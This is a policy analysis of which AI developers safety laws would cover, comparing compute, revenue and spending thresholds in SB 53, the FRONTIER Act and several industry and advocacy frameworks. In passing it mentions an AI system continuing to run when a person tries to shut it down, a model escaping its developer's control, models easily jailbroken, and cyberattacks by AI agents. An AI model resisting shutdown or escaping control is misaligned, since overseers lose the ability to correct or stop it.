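Since the Carnegie paper appeared, AI companies, advocacy groups and members of Congress have proposed several other triggers. Which developers a law would cover depends on the details of each test and on how the proposal combines them. Requiring a developer to meet two tests limits over-coverage, where a law reaches developers whose models do not pose the risk, because each test can exempt a developer that the other would have covered. If meeting either test is enough, each can cover a developer that the other would have missed, which limits under-coverage.

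Anthropic has proposed revenue thresholds twice. Its July 2025 transparency framework, the source of SB 53's original $100 million figure, came out on the same day as the Carnegie paper. It published a broader framework in June 2026 and has since shared a draft federal bill based on it with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the June framework covers developers of very large models that also have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Only revenue from AI counts, so a bank's mortgage business would not bring it under the rules. The spending test covers developers that have invested heavily but sold little.

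OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 is much less specific. It recommends that "large frontier developers" hire an independent auditor every year, and asks Congress to build on the laws in California and New York and on a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. OpenAI may therefore have had the states' $500 million figure in mind. But the blueprint doesn't define the threshold, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that without a defined threshold, nobody can tell whether the plan would protect startups or entrench the leading companies.

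In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft copied the states' revenue test and extended it to a lower tier of developers. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would have to exceed 10^26 operations and, including its affiliates, $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. To count as a frontier developer, it would need more than $50 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws apply no revenue condition to this lower tier.

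A developer with $40 million in revenue has light duties under the state laws, but under that $50 million floor it would have had none of the draft's duties for frontier developers. The draft would also have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so the states probably couldn't have enforced their own light duties against that developer during that time.

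Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. On July 23, they introduced its safety provisions as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with quite different thresholds from the draft's. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would also need more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A new tier of "very large" developers would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

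These amounts are totals for the preceding 36 months and again include affiliates. For a large developer, the spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in the Carnegie paper's sample clause, and the revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year. Spending would decide whether most developers fall in this tier, and revenue would exempt only those that had hardly begun to sell anything. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

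Trahan's summary does not explain why the sponsors moved away from the states' test. The press release for the bill, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), says only that the tiers reflect "the size of a frontier AI developer". The change is still notable because the same two legislators had the revenue test in their draft before choosing to rely mainly on spending.

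California decides a company's status from its totals for the previous calendar year, while the FRONTIER Act would recalculate the totals on the first day of every month. A developer that crossed the bill's threshold would have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework, whereas the state laws give no grace period. The bill counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training. This simplifies the accounting, but a developer just under $1 billion could enter the more heavily regulated tier by spending more on safety tests.

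Unlike the state laws, the bill would let a regulator change the thresholds. A new official in the Department of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, taking into account more efficient algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. The sponsors evidently did not expect any of the three measures to stay accurate without review. But the official could only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, it might be sensible to lower the compute threshold, but that would require a new act of Congress.

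*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has no revenue threshold. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The original RAISE Act also used $100 million, but as a cumulative total rather than a yearly one. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

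Other members of Congress have proposed laws with no financial test. In 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require government testing of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of "superintelligence". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of the term lists abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared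 that this kind of trigger would discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities.

| Proposal | Compute | Money | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample clause, July 2025 | None | More than $1 billion on AI research and development, in the last calendar year or planned for this one | Spending alone |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Compute alone |
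| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million (frontier developer) or $500 million (large), in the last calendar year | Compute and revenue |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | "Very large models", in Baker Botts' summary | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Compute, and either revenue or spending |
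| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | Compute, revenue and spending |
| ARI's framework, August 2026 | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Compute and spending |

The laws and proposals differ in how they would treat the bank described earlier, which has $20 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, and trains its own model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose it spends $250 million a year on AI development, including $150 million on training. California, New York and the Great American AI Act would place it in the heavier tier, and ARI's framework would also cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the lighter duties, because its AI development spending over three years comes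 to $750 million. Anthropic's framework and the Carnegie paper's sample clause would not cover it at all.

The federal thresholds may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state laws, incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. None of them involves the revenue or spending thresholds.

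## The case against using revenue as a measure of danger

A revenue test, like a spending test, measures a company's finances, but the harm the law aims to prevent comes from a model. Critics argue that revenue is therefore a poor guide to which developers need to take precautions.

### Small developers with powerful models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of the Working Group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. It says a threshold could be based on facts about the developer, such as its staff or revenue; the money or computing operations used to build the model; the model's performance, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities; or the model's impact, such as the number of businesses that use it.

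They call "generic developer-level thresholds" generally undesirable in AI, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. Such thresholds can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI, because company-wide figures don't separate AI work from the rest of the business.

The report came out on June 17, 2025, a month before SB 53 had a revenue test, and it takes no position on any bill. The point about huge firms applies only weakly to SB 53, because a firm must train a model above 10^26 operations before its revenue matters. In *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's last weeks in the legislature, technology policy analyst Neil Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, but he expects those outside AI to license a model rather than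 build one.

The point about small firms is more serious, though DeepSeek is an awkward example. If a small company can build an influential model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute test excludes it from California's law whatever its revenue. The revenue test matters only when a small company passes 10^26 operations, because it then exempts the company from the heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by head count. That is a good reason not to count employees but a weak reason to ignore revenue, since a lab with a modest staff can have very large sales.

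The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, quote the report's warning at length in their September letter to support their objection to judging developers by size. The letter is printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Chilson argues that if legislators fear what very large models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, because such a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He thinks the exemption contradicts SB 53's own reasoning, but he isn't asking California to regulate startups more heavily. He thinks the risks are small, that the bill would do little to reduce them, and that its costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. The legislature could remove the contradiction by dropping the duties for everyone.

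### Testing what the model can do

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that foundation models need separate treatment because of the models' own characteristics, and that the companies making them vary considerably. The Institute for Law & AI published these comments in response to a March draft of the California report, but the views are Arnold and Bernardo's own. They prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones, provided that legislators combine compute with something else, and they mainly suggest capability tests. Compute would serve as a first filter, and evaluators would then check what the remaining models can do.

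Suppose the lab with no sales and the bank described earlier have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and tests show that only the lab's model is dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo's approach could then place the heavier duties on the lab alone, whereas SB 53 would place them on the bank alone, because only the bank has enough revenue.

A capability trigger would require somebody to run tests first. Much of SB 53 requires large developers to decide how to look for dangerous capabilities and then report what they find. A law that imposed these duties only after a worrying result would need another way to get that result, such as requiring every developer above 10^26 operations to run tests or having the government run them. Bommasani and colleagues also consider it unsettled which evaluations can be trusted enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that a capability trigger would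 discourage companies from testing at all.

### Revenue and compute compared

Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a threshold by when a developer can know the quantity it uses, how easy that quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh similar criteria in its yearly review of the definitions. Arnold and Bernardo asked the Working Group to consider four more: how closely the quantity tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is to the companies it affects, and how adaptable it is.

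A developer can estimate its training compute before a run starts, since it needs the figure for its budget. It also knows last year's revenue, so it can work out its status for the current year. Planning is harder for a run that starts in October for release in March, because the developer's status in March depends on revenue for a year that hasn't ended when the run starts. Both measures are still available before capability test results, which require a finished model, and user numbers, which require a released one.

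Revenue is easier to measure than compute because companies already keep accounts, whereas counting operations requires deciding how to treat distillation and synthetic data (training material generated by other models). But revenue can be ambiguous too. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's model through a cloud company that keeps a fifth of the money. The lab exceeds the threshold if its gross revenues include the whole sum, but not if they include only the $480 million it receives.

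A data center operator may be able to check how much compute a developer has used, and an auditor can check its revenue, but the public can check neither for a private lab. This matters because each company initially decides for itself whether the law covers it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this judgment to the companies, many of which then did nothing.

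Revenue does worst at tracking risk. Arnold and Bernardo think training compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, except in some specialized models. Newer models also gain from computation they use while answering, but when models use the same amount, the one with more training compute tends to perform better. Bommasani and colleagues are more doubtful about compute, partly because it doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it.

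SB 53 applies the revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute test, and revenue adds very little information about a model's capability once the number of operations is known. If two labs have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, we can't tell from last year's sales which model would be more help to someone building a weapon. None of these critics gives figures on whether low-revenue developers above 10^26 operations have safer or more dangerous models.

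A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a revenue threshold. Arnold and Bernardo note that compute contributes a great deal to a model's capabilities, so a developer that cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold will probably get a worse model, though they concede that distillation is an exception. A company can avoid a revenue threshold without weakening the model. Chilson warns that revenue thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt firms. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in sales could pay an independent lab $200 million to train a model. If the lab's total sales stay below $500 million and the retailer doesn't control the lab, the lab has only the light duties. The retailer has none, unless a court decides that the retailer itself trained the model.

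Compute and revenue thresholds are about equally clear. Arnold and Bernardo expect most developers to know which side of a compute threshold they are on, because developers' compute totals usually differ by orders of magnitude. A company with $20 million or $20 billion in sales also knows which side of the revenue threshold it is on. Companies near the revenue threshold may have to wait for a court to decide what "gross revenues" or "control" means, because the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to rewrite the definition.

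Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold adapts automatically. As training methods improve, the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model, and SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. Arnold and Bernardo think thresholds based on capability or risk would adapt more naturally than compute thresholds.

### Matching the threshold to its purpose

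Defenders of the revenue test can reply that it was not meant to measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues themselves recommend starting with a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. They suggest using test results if the aim is to discourage misuse of certain capabilities, and exempting small businesses by head count or revenue if the aim is to encourage startups. California's committee said the revenue test was meant to protect startups. The trade groups' letter, as the committee printed it, does not mention this advice from Bommasani and colleagues.

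Arnold and Bernardo also list small businesses among the common candidates for an exemption. They suggest tiers in which smaller companies would have to file some reports but not carry out the same evaluations as larger ones, which is close to California's two tiers. The California report and Arnold and Bernardo's comments both reject company size as the main way to find dangerous models, but both are compatible with adding a revenue test to a compute test.

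This explains well why the exemption exists, but it doesn't show that the exemption is safe. It also depends on $500 million being a sensible limit for a startup. Bommasani and colleagues' example of a revenue exemption is the Fair Labor Standards Act, which frees some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping. California's threshold is a thousand times higher. A lab with $400 million in sales that can train a model above 10^26 operations can probably afford to write a safety framework.

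Defenders can also point out that Bommasani and colleagues warn against using compute alone, and that SB 53 adds a revenue test. They strengthened this warning in the final version of their paper, after commenters on the draft disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are. But if compute is only a first filter, as they recommend, the next step should help assess the risk. The revenue test just exempts some of the companies that the filter has identified.

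California's revenue test can only exempt developers, whereas the European Union's AI Act, which critics cite as more flexible, lets the regulator use other criteria to add models that the operation count missed. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that no numerical threshold has caught.

Anthropic may be right that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models, but the revenue test matters only for companies that exceed the compute threshold, and those companies have already developed one. The argument suggests that the exemption will seldom apply, but it is no guide to how dangerous the exempt models are.

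### Danger from ability and danger from wide use

A better defense is that revenue is a proxy for how many people use a model. The number of users matters even when the danger comes from what the model can do. Suppose each user independently has a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. With *N* users, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10^-8)^*N*, which is about 1% for a million users and 63% for 100 million. Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks, which Chilson's comparison leaves out.

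However, this calculation assumes that malicious people choose their models the way everyone else does. Someone planning an attack might look for the model with the weakest safeguards, which could come from a small lab. Some of the dangers that SB 53 addresses can also arise without customers. A thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, or a model could escape its developer's control during internal use.

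Revenue is also a rough measure of reach. A lab that gives its model away could have millions of users and no revenue, while a lab with hardly any users could earn a lot by selling an expensive service to a few banks. Under SB 53, revenue from businesses unrelated to AI counts too. The number of users would measure reach more directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies extra scrutiny to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But Bommasani and colleagues note that AI developers may not know how many users they have, especially if they have released a model openly for others to run.

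Revenue is a better measure of danger when the danger comes from wide use. If thousands of employers use one company's model to screen job applicants, a bias in it could affect millions of people, and the company probably has large sales. But a biased hiring tool would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Wide use matters most for the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks and serious crimes by models acting without meaningful human oversight, because a widely used model has more opportunities to cause such harm.

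Revenue could also indicate which companies are able to comply. The committee described the companies in the heavier tier as "better-resourced", and this is probably the most natural reading of the $500 million threshold. But revenue is an imperfect measure even of this, because a lab with $600 million in sales may be losing money, and one with no sales may have billions from investors and a large legal department. Counting those investments would better show what a company can afford, but it would also put some of the startups that legislators wanted to protect in the heavier tier.

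### The finding on smaller companies

The California legislature found in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", according to AGORA's copy of the act.

Chilson reads this as nearly an admission that the exemption is provisional. He thinks it came from Wiener's efforts to build a coalition, not from a principle about risk. He advises companies that rely on it to plan as though it will narrow or vanish once politicians have the will to change it.

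The wording gives him some support because it mentions smaller companies separately from models behind the frontier. This suggests that legislators knew a small company might build a dangerous model at the frontier. The revenue test already exempts such a company from the heavier duties, but they treated this as a problem for later. The finding also sets no date or condition for acting, and the enacted law omits the July 2025 text's instruction that the Attorney General report on dangerous developers with fewer resources.

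The Department of Technology's yearly review could partly fill the gap. The committee expected the department might recommend definitions based on what models can do, rather than only on compute or revenue. But the statute reserves the heavier tier for well-resourced companies, so recommending that tier for a dangerous developer with few resources would go against the department's instructions. Legislators would probably have to raise the idea themselves.

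## Whether the revenue test depends less on forecasts

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, but a revenue test could still be worth having if it goes out of date more slowly than a compute test. Legislators who set a threshold of 10^26 operations have to guess what that much compute will cost in later years, how far the leading labs will exceed it, how capable a model trained with it will be, and whether training will remain the main source of a model's abilities. A wrong guess can leave the compute threshold too low or too high, and a revenue test helps only if that threshold is too low.

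### How a compute threshold goes wrong

The most obvious risk is that computing becomes cheap enough for small companies to reach the compute threshold. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told Fortune (2025) that the bill applied only to training that "costs hundreds of millions of dollars, something that a tiny startup can’t do". This was a reasonable defense in 2025, but it depends on the price of computing, which isn't part of the compute test.

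A rough calculation illustrates how long the defense might hold. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. These figures roughly fit Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and manages perhaps 40% of that during training. The chips in the newest big data centers of 2026 are about two and a half times as fast. At the same 40%, they would need about 28 million chip-hours, so they would be cheaper unless they rented for more than $5 an hour.

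If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, the $139 million run costs $68 million after two years and $23 million after five. The five-year cost is $62 million if prices fall by 15% a year, and $7 million if they fall by 45%. A well-funded startup could afford any of these amounts.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, if trends hold. There would be fewer developers than models, since one lab can release several. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, calls this growth "scope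 creep".

The leading labs could also move so far beyond 10^26 operations that a model at the threshold is no longer near the frontier. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest run would be 125 times bigger after three years. A developer that matched the leaders at 10^26 operations and stayed there would then be using less than 1% of their compute, but it would still be a frontier developer under both state laws.

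Whether a threshold far below the frontier covers too many developers depends on the law's purpose. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. But if the law is meant to address abilities that only the newest models have, such a threshold covers many developers unnecessarily.

A forecast based on Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year would have greatly overestimated the compute behind the best models. Growth at that rate would have multiplied training compute by about 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, but most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times as much as GPT-4. The largest training runs kept growing, but they didn't always produce the best models.

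Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that trend, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining, the initial run through huge amounts of data. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. This comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included.

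OpenAI got a better model from a smaller training run by changing its training method. Until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a lab using them could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a lab spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match the performance that used to take $200 million and $2 million. At that ratio, a model that once needed 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 5.4 × 10^25, below the legal threshold.

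SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a lab can't hide operations by moving them to post-training. But the total shrinks while the model stays just as capable. The law's definition also leaves out the operations a model performs while answering, and it doesn't mention experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data either, so it is debatable whether a small model's total should include the compute behind a larger model that wrote its training text.

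Before GPT-5 came out, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major law on frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the main way to make models more capable. That assumption was convenient for regulators because big runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which outsiders can track. If the assumption fails, he expects many more companies to produce frontier models, by more varied methods. Epoch AI thinks the break from rapid growth in training compute may be temporary. One estimate it cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, a pace labs probably can't sustain for much more than a year. After that, total training compute would start growing quickly again.

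Better algorithms can let developers build models with dangerous abilities using less compute than the threshold, even if the kind of training doesn't change. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, states that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If that continues for five years, developers will need about 7.4 × 10^24 operations to achieve what takes 10^26 today. At the falling prices in the earlier illustration, that training would cost less than $2 million.

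Developers have already trained capable models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

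Models that anyone can download are also close behind the leading ones. Epoch AI expects new frontier abilities to become widely available, without restrictions on their use, in less than a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Some of these open-weight models may themselves exceed 10^26 operations, so we can't infer from the gap how many dangerous models a compute test would miss. But the gap does suggest that long-term safety can depend on what developers behind the frontier build.

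### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

Set notation helps show which of these mistakes a revenue test can correct. Let C be the developers that pass the compute test, R those that pass the revenue test, and D those whose models are dangerous enough to warrant the heavier duties. California and New York apply those duties to C ∩ R, the developers that pass both tests.

When a law covers only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, the revenue test can only remove developers that the compute test would cover. This reduces over-coverage if the removed developers are not dangerous. The law still misses every dangerous developer below the compute threshold, and it also misses any above it whose revenue is too low.

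A law that applied to C ∪ R, the developers that pass at least one of the tests, would cover every developer in C and possibly others. As a hypothetical illustration of the trade-off, suppose 40 developers are above 10^26 operations, 12 of them have revenue above $500 million, and another 20 developers have that much revenue but less compute. Thirteen developers are dangerous: eight with high compute and high revenue, two with high compute only, one with high revenue only, and two with neither.

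| Rule | Developers covered | Covered but not dangerous | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| Compute and revenue | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Compute or revenue | 60 | 49 | 2 |
| Revenue alone | 32 | 23 | 4 |

Requiring developers to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds burdens far fewer harmless developers but misses two additional dangerous ones. No rule in the table covers the two dangerous developers with little compute and little revenue.

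The next table applies the same reasoning to each way the forecast can fail. It assumes that all the rules cover only companies that train general-purpose models, since a revenue test alone would otherwise cover supermarkets. The company trigger could be revenue or spending on AI research.

| What goes wrong | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue | Company trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
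| Operations get cheaper, so many firms pass 10^26 | Covers many small firms | Removes the small firms | Covers the small firms and every large developer | Leaves small firms out |
| The frontier moves far above 10^26 | Covers developers well behind the frontier | Covers them only if they are large | Covers them at any size, and every large developer | Covers large developers, at the frontier or not |
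| Abilities come from reinforcement learning, inference or distillation | Misses models whose official total is too low | Misses the same models, and small firms too | Covers large developers whatever the total | Covers large developers without counting operations |
| Better algorithms bring dangerous abilities below 10^26 | Misses those models | Misses them, whatever the developer's revenue | Covers them at large developers only | Covers them at large developers only |

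The revenue test is thus a hedge against cheap computing and, in part, against the frontier moving past the compute threshold. It does not address the other two failures, which GPT-5 and DeepSeek illustrate.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation. It would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A developer that built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations would therefore be covered if it met both spending thresholds. But the rule depends on prices, as SB 1047's cost test did, so a developer of a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds as computing gets cheaper.

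The European Union's AI Act lets the regulator add models that fall below its operation count threshold, but Caputo doubts that this power will have much effect. The EU's AI Office has limited staff and can't evaluate every model, so he expects that the threshold will usually determine which models are included.

As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers a developer only if its model is large enough and the developer has enough AI revenue or research spending. Counting research spending brings in rich labs with no sales, which a revenue test alone would miss, but labs whose models are too small are still left out.

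A revenue test can also reduce under-coverage indirectly. If compute is the only test, lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would put the heavier duties on many small firms, so legislators have a reason to keep it high. If a revenue test protects those firms, legislators can lower the compute threshold and cover large companies that build dangerous models with less compute. California added a revenue test but left the compute threshold at 10^26.

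Anthropic's draft federal bill sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks's October 2026 complaint that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably wrong if the draft keeps the financial condition from the June framework, because a startup above the threshold would then be exempt unless it also had very large AI revenue or a very large research budget. Without that condition, his worry is sensible, and falling compute prices would make it more pressing every year.

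### The forecasts inside the revenue test

The revenue test may not depend on a forecast of computing prices, but it depends on other forecasts, most importantly that developers will have large sales before they train dangerous models.

The revenue test assumes that a company able to afford a frontier training run will also have high revenue. This is fairly plausible when 10^26 operations cost $139 million, because few companies without a successful product can raise that much for one run, although some can. When the same run costs $23 million, many more such companies can afford it, and the law exempts them from the heavier duties. Cheap computing therefore weakens the assumption behind the revenue test, even though the test is supposed to solve the problem of cheap computing.

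The effect of the exemption depends on how capable the exempt models are. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, a training run of 10^26 operations in five years will produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations today. Small firms that pass the compute threshold then will be building stronger models than the large firms that pass it now. If only models near the future frontier are dangerous, the exemption does what legislators wanted and spares small firms unnecessary paperwork. If today's frontier models are already close to dangerous, it exempts developers the law should cover. Compute and revenue figures can't show which case applies, because the danger depends on what the models can do and how well society has prepared for them.

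The link between capable models and large sales may also weaken. Epoch AI argues that a company can't easily keep a market advantage by offering a fixed level of ability, because open models catch up quickly. Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", despite all their users. If similar models are available cheaply or for free, competition might leave the developer of a very capable model with little revenue, even though the model would be no safer.

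The revenue test also depends on a second forecast, that $500 million will remain a sensible dividing line. The definition quoted on the California Department of Technology's website does not adjust for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years and about $372 million after ten, so the heavier tier would slowly take in smaller companies. This problem is minor compared with what can happen to a compute threshold. Over five years, inflation would lower the revenue threshold's real value by about 14%, while the illustrative price of an operation falls by a factor of six and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 13.

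Very fast growth in demand for AI, like general inflation, could make the figure obsolete, because $500 million could become an ordinary amount for an AI company to earn. A developer with $20 million in annual sales that triples them every year reaches $540 million after three years. If dozens of firms did this, the heavier tier would no longer cover only a few leaders, and some of the over-coverage the revenue test had removed would return. Legislators would then need to predict the growth of the AI market, which may be no easier than predicting the growth of training runs.

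Fast growth also makes the one-year lag more important. Since the revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, a developer whose revenue multiplies by *g* each year can take in up to $500 million × *g* in the current year and stay out of the heavier tier. That limit is $550 million for a company growing 10% a year, so the lag hardly matters, but it is $2 billion for one that quadruples its sales. The companies whose models are spreading fastest therefore benefit most from the delay.

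Models can change a lot in a year. If Mozilla's estimate is right, a fast-growing developer could match the abilities of today's leading closed models and then spend most of a year in the lighter tier. The compute test applies from the start of a training run, so it avoids this delay.

The revenue test still has some use as a hedge, because it requires very little forecasting if the aim is to protect small businesses. A legislator who doubts any prediction about chip prices can still be fairly confident that a company with $5 million in sales is small and will find the heavier duties harder to bear than a company with $5 billion. The test requires much more forecasting if the aim is to find the dangerous developers, because someone then has to predict which companies will build dangerous models and whether they will have earned revenue first.

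### The annual review

California relies on a yearly review by the Department of Technology to correct for bad forecasts of compute or revenue. The review replaced a proposal to give the Attorney General rulemaking power. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed the review under "responsiveness" and said the department would recommend appropriate updates to the law.

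The statute reproduced by Public.Law sets a different aim for each of the three definitions under review. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier. If the leading labs move far above 10^26 operations, the department has good grounds to recommend a higher number. It could also recommend a lower number or another measure if more efficient models reach the frontier with less compute. It does not have the same freedom with "large frontier developer", which must continue to apply to well-resourced firms.

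Besides the practical criteria of early notice, simplicity and outside verification, the department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. So if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July 2026 form, the department might have to recommend a definition based mainly on AI spending, even if it thought the revenue test was working well.

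The California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions through a form on its website, and said it would review only those it received before June 1, 2026. It also said it might make responses public, along with the commenters' names. The page showed no responses in May, and it is unclear what the commenters asked for.

Published commentary suggests what the department will have to weigh. Reason Foundation wants California to keep updating its definition of the frontier and to follow national and international standards, so that developers don't face a different test in every state. It fears that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering old, inefficient ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early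 decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

The first review is due by January 1, 2027. As of August 2026, the entry for it in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. On November 16, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, the California Government Operations Agency published a separate report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends giving state officials the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations from the report, including licensing auditors and cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but none to change the compute or revenue threshold. The report's recommendations aren't binding either, according to UA.News' *California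 proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

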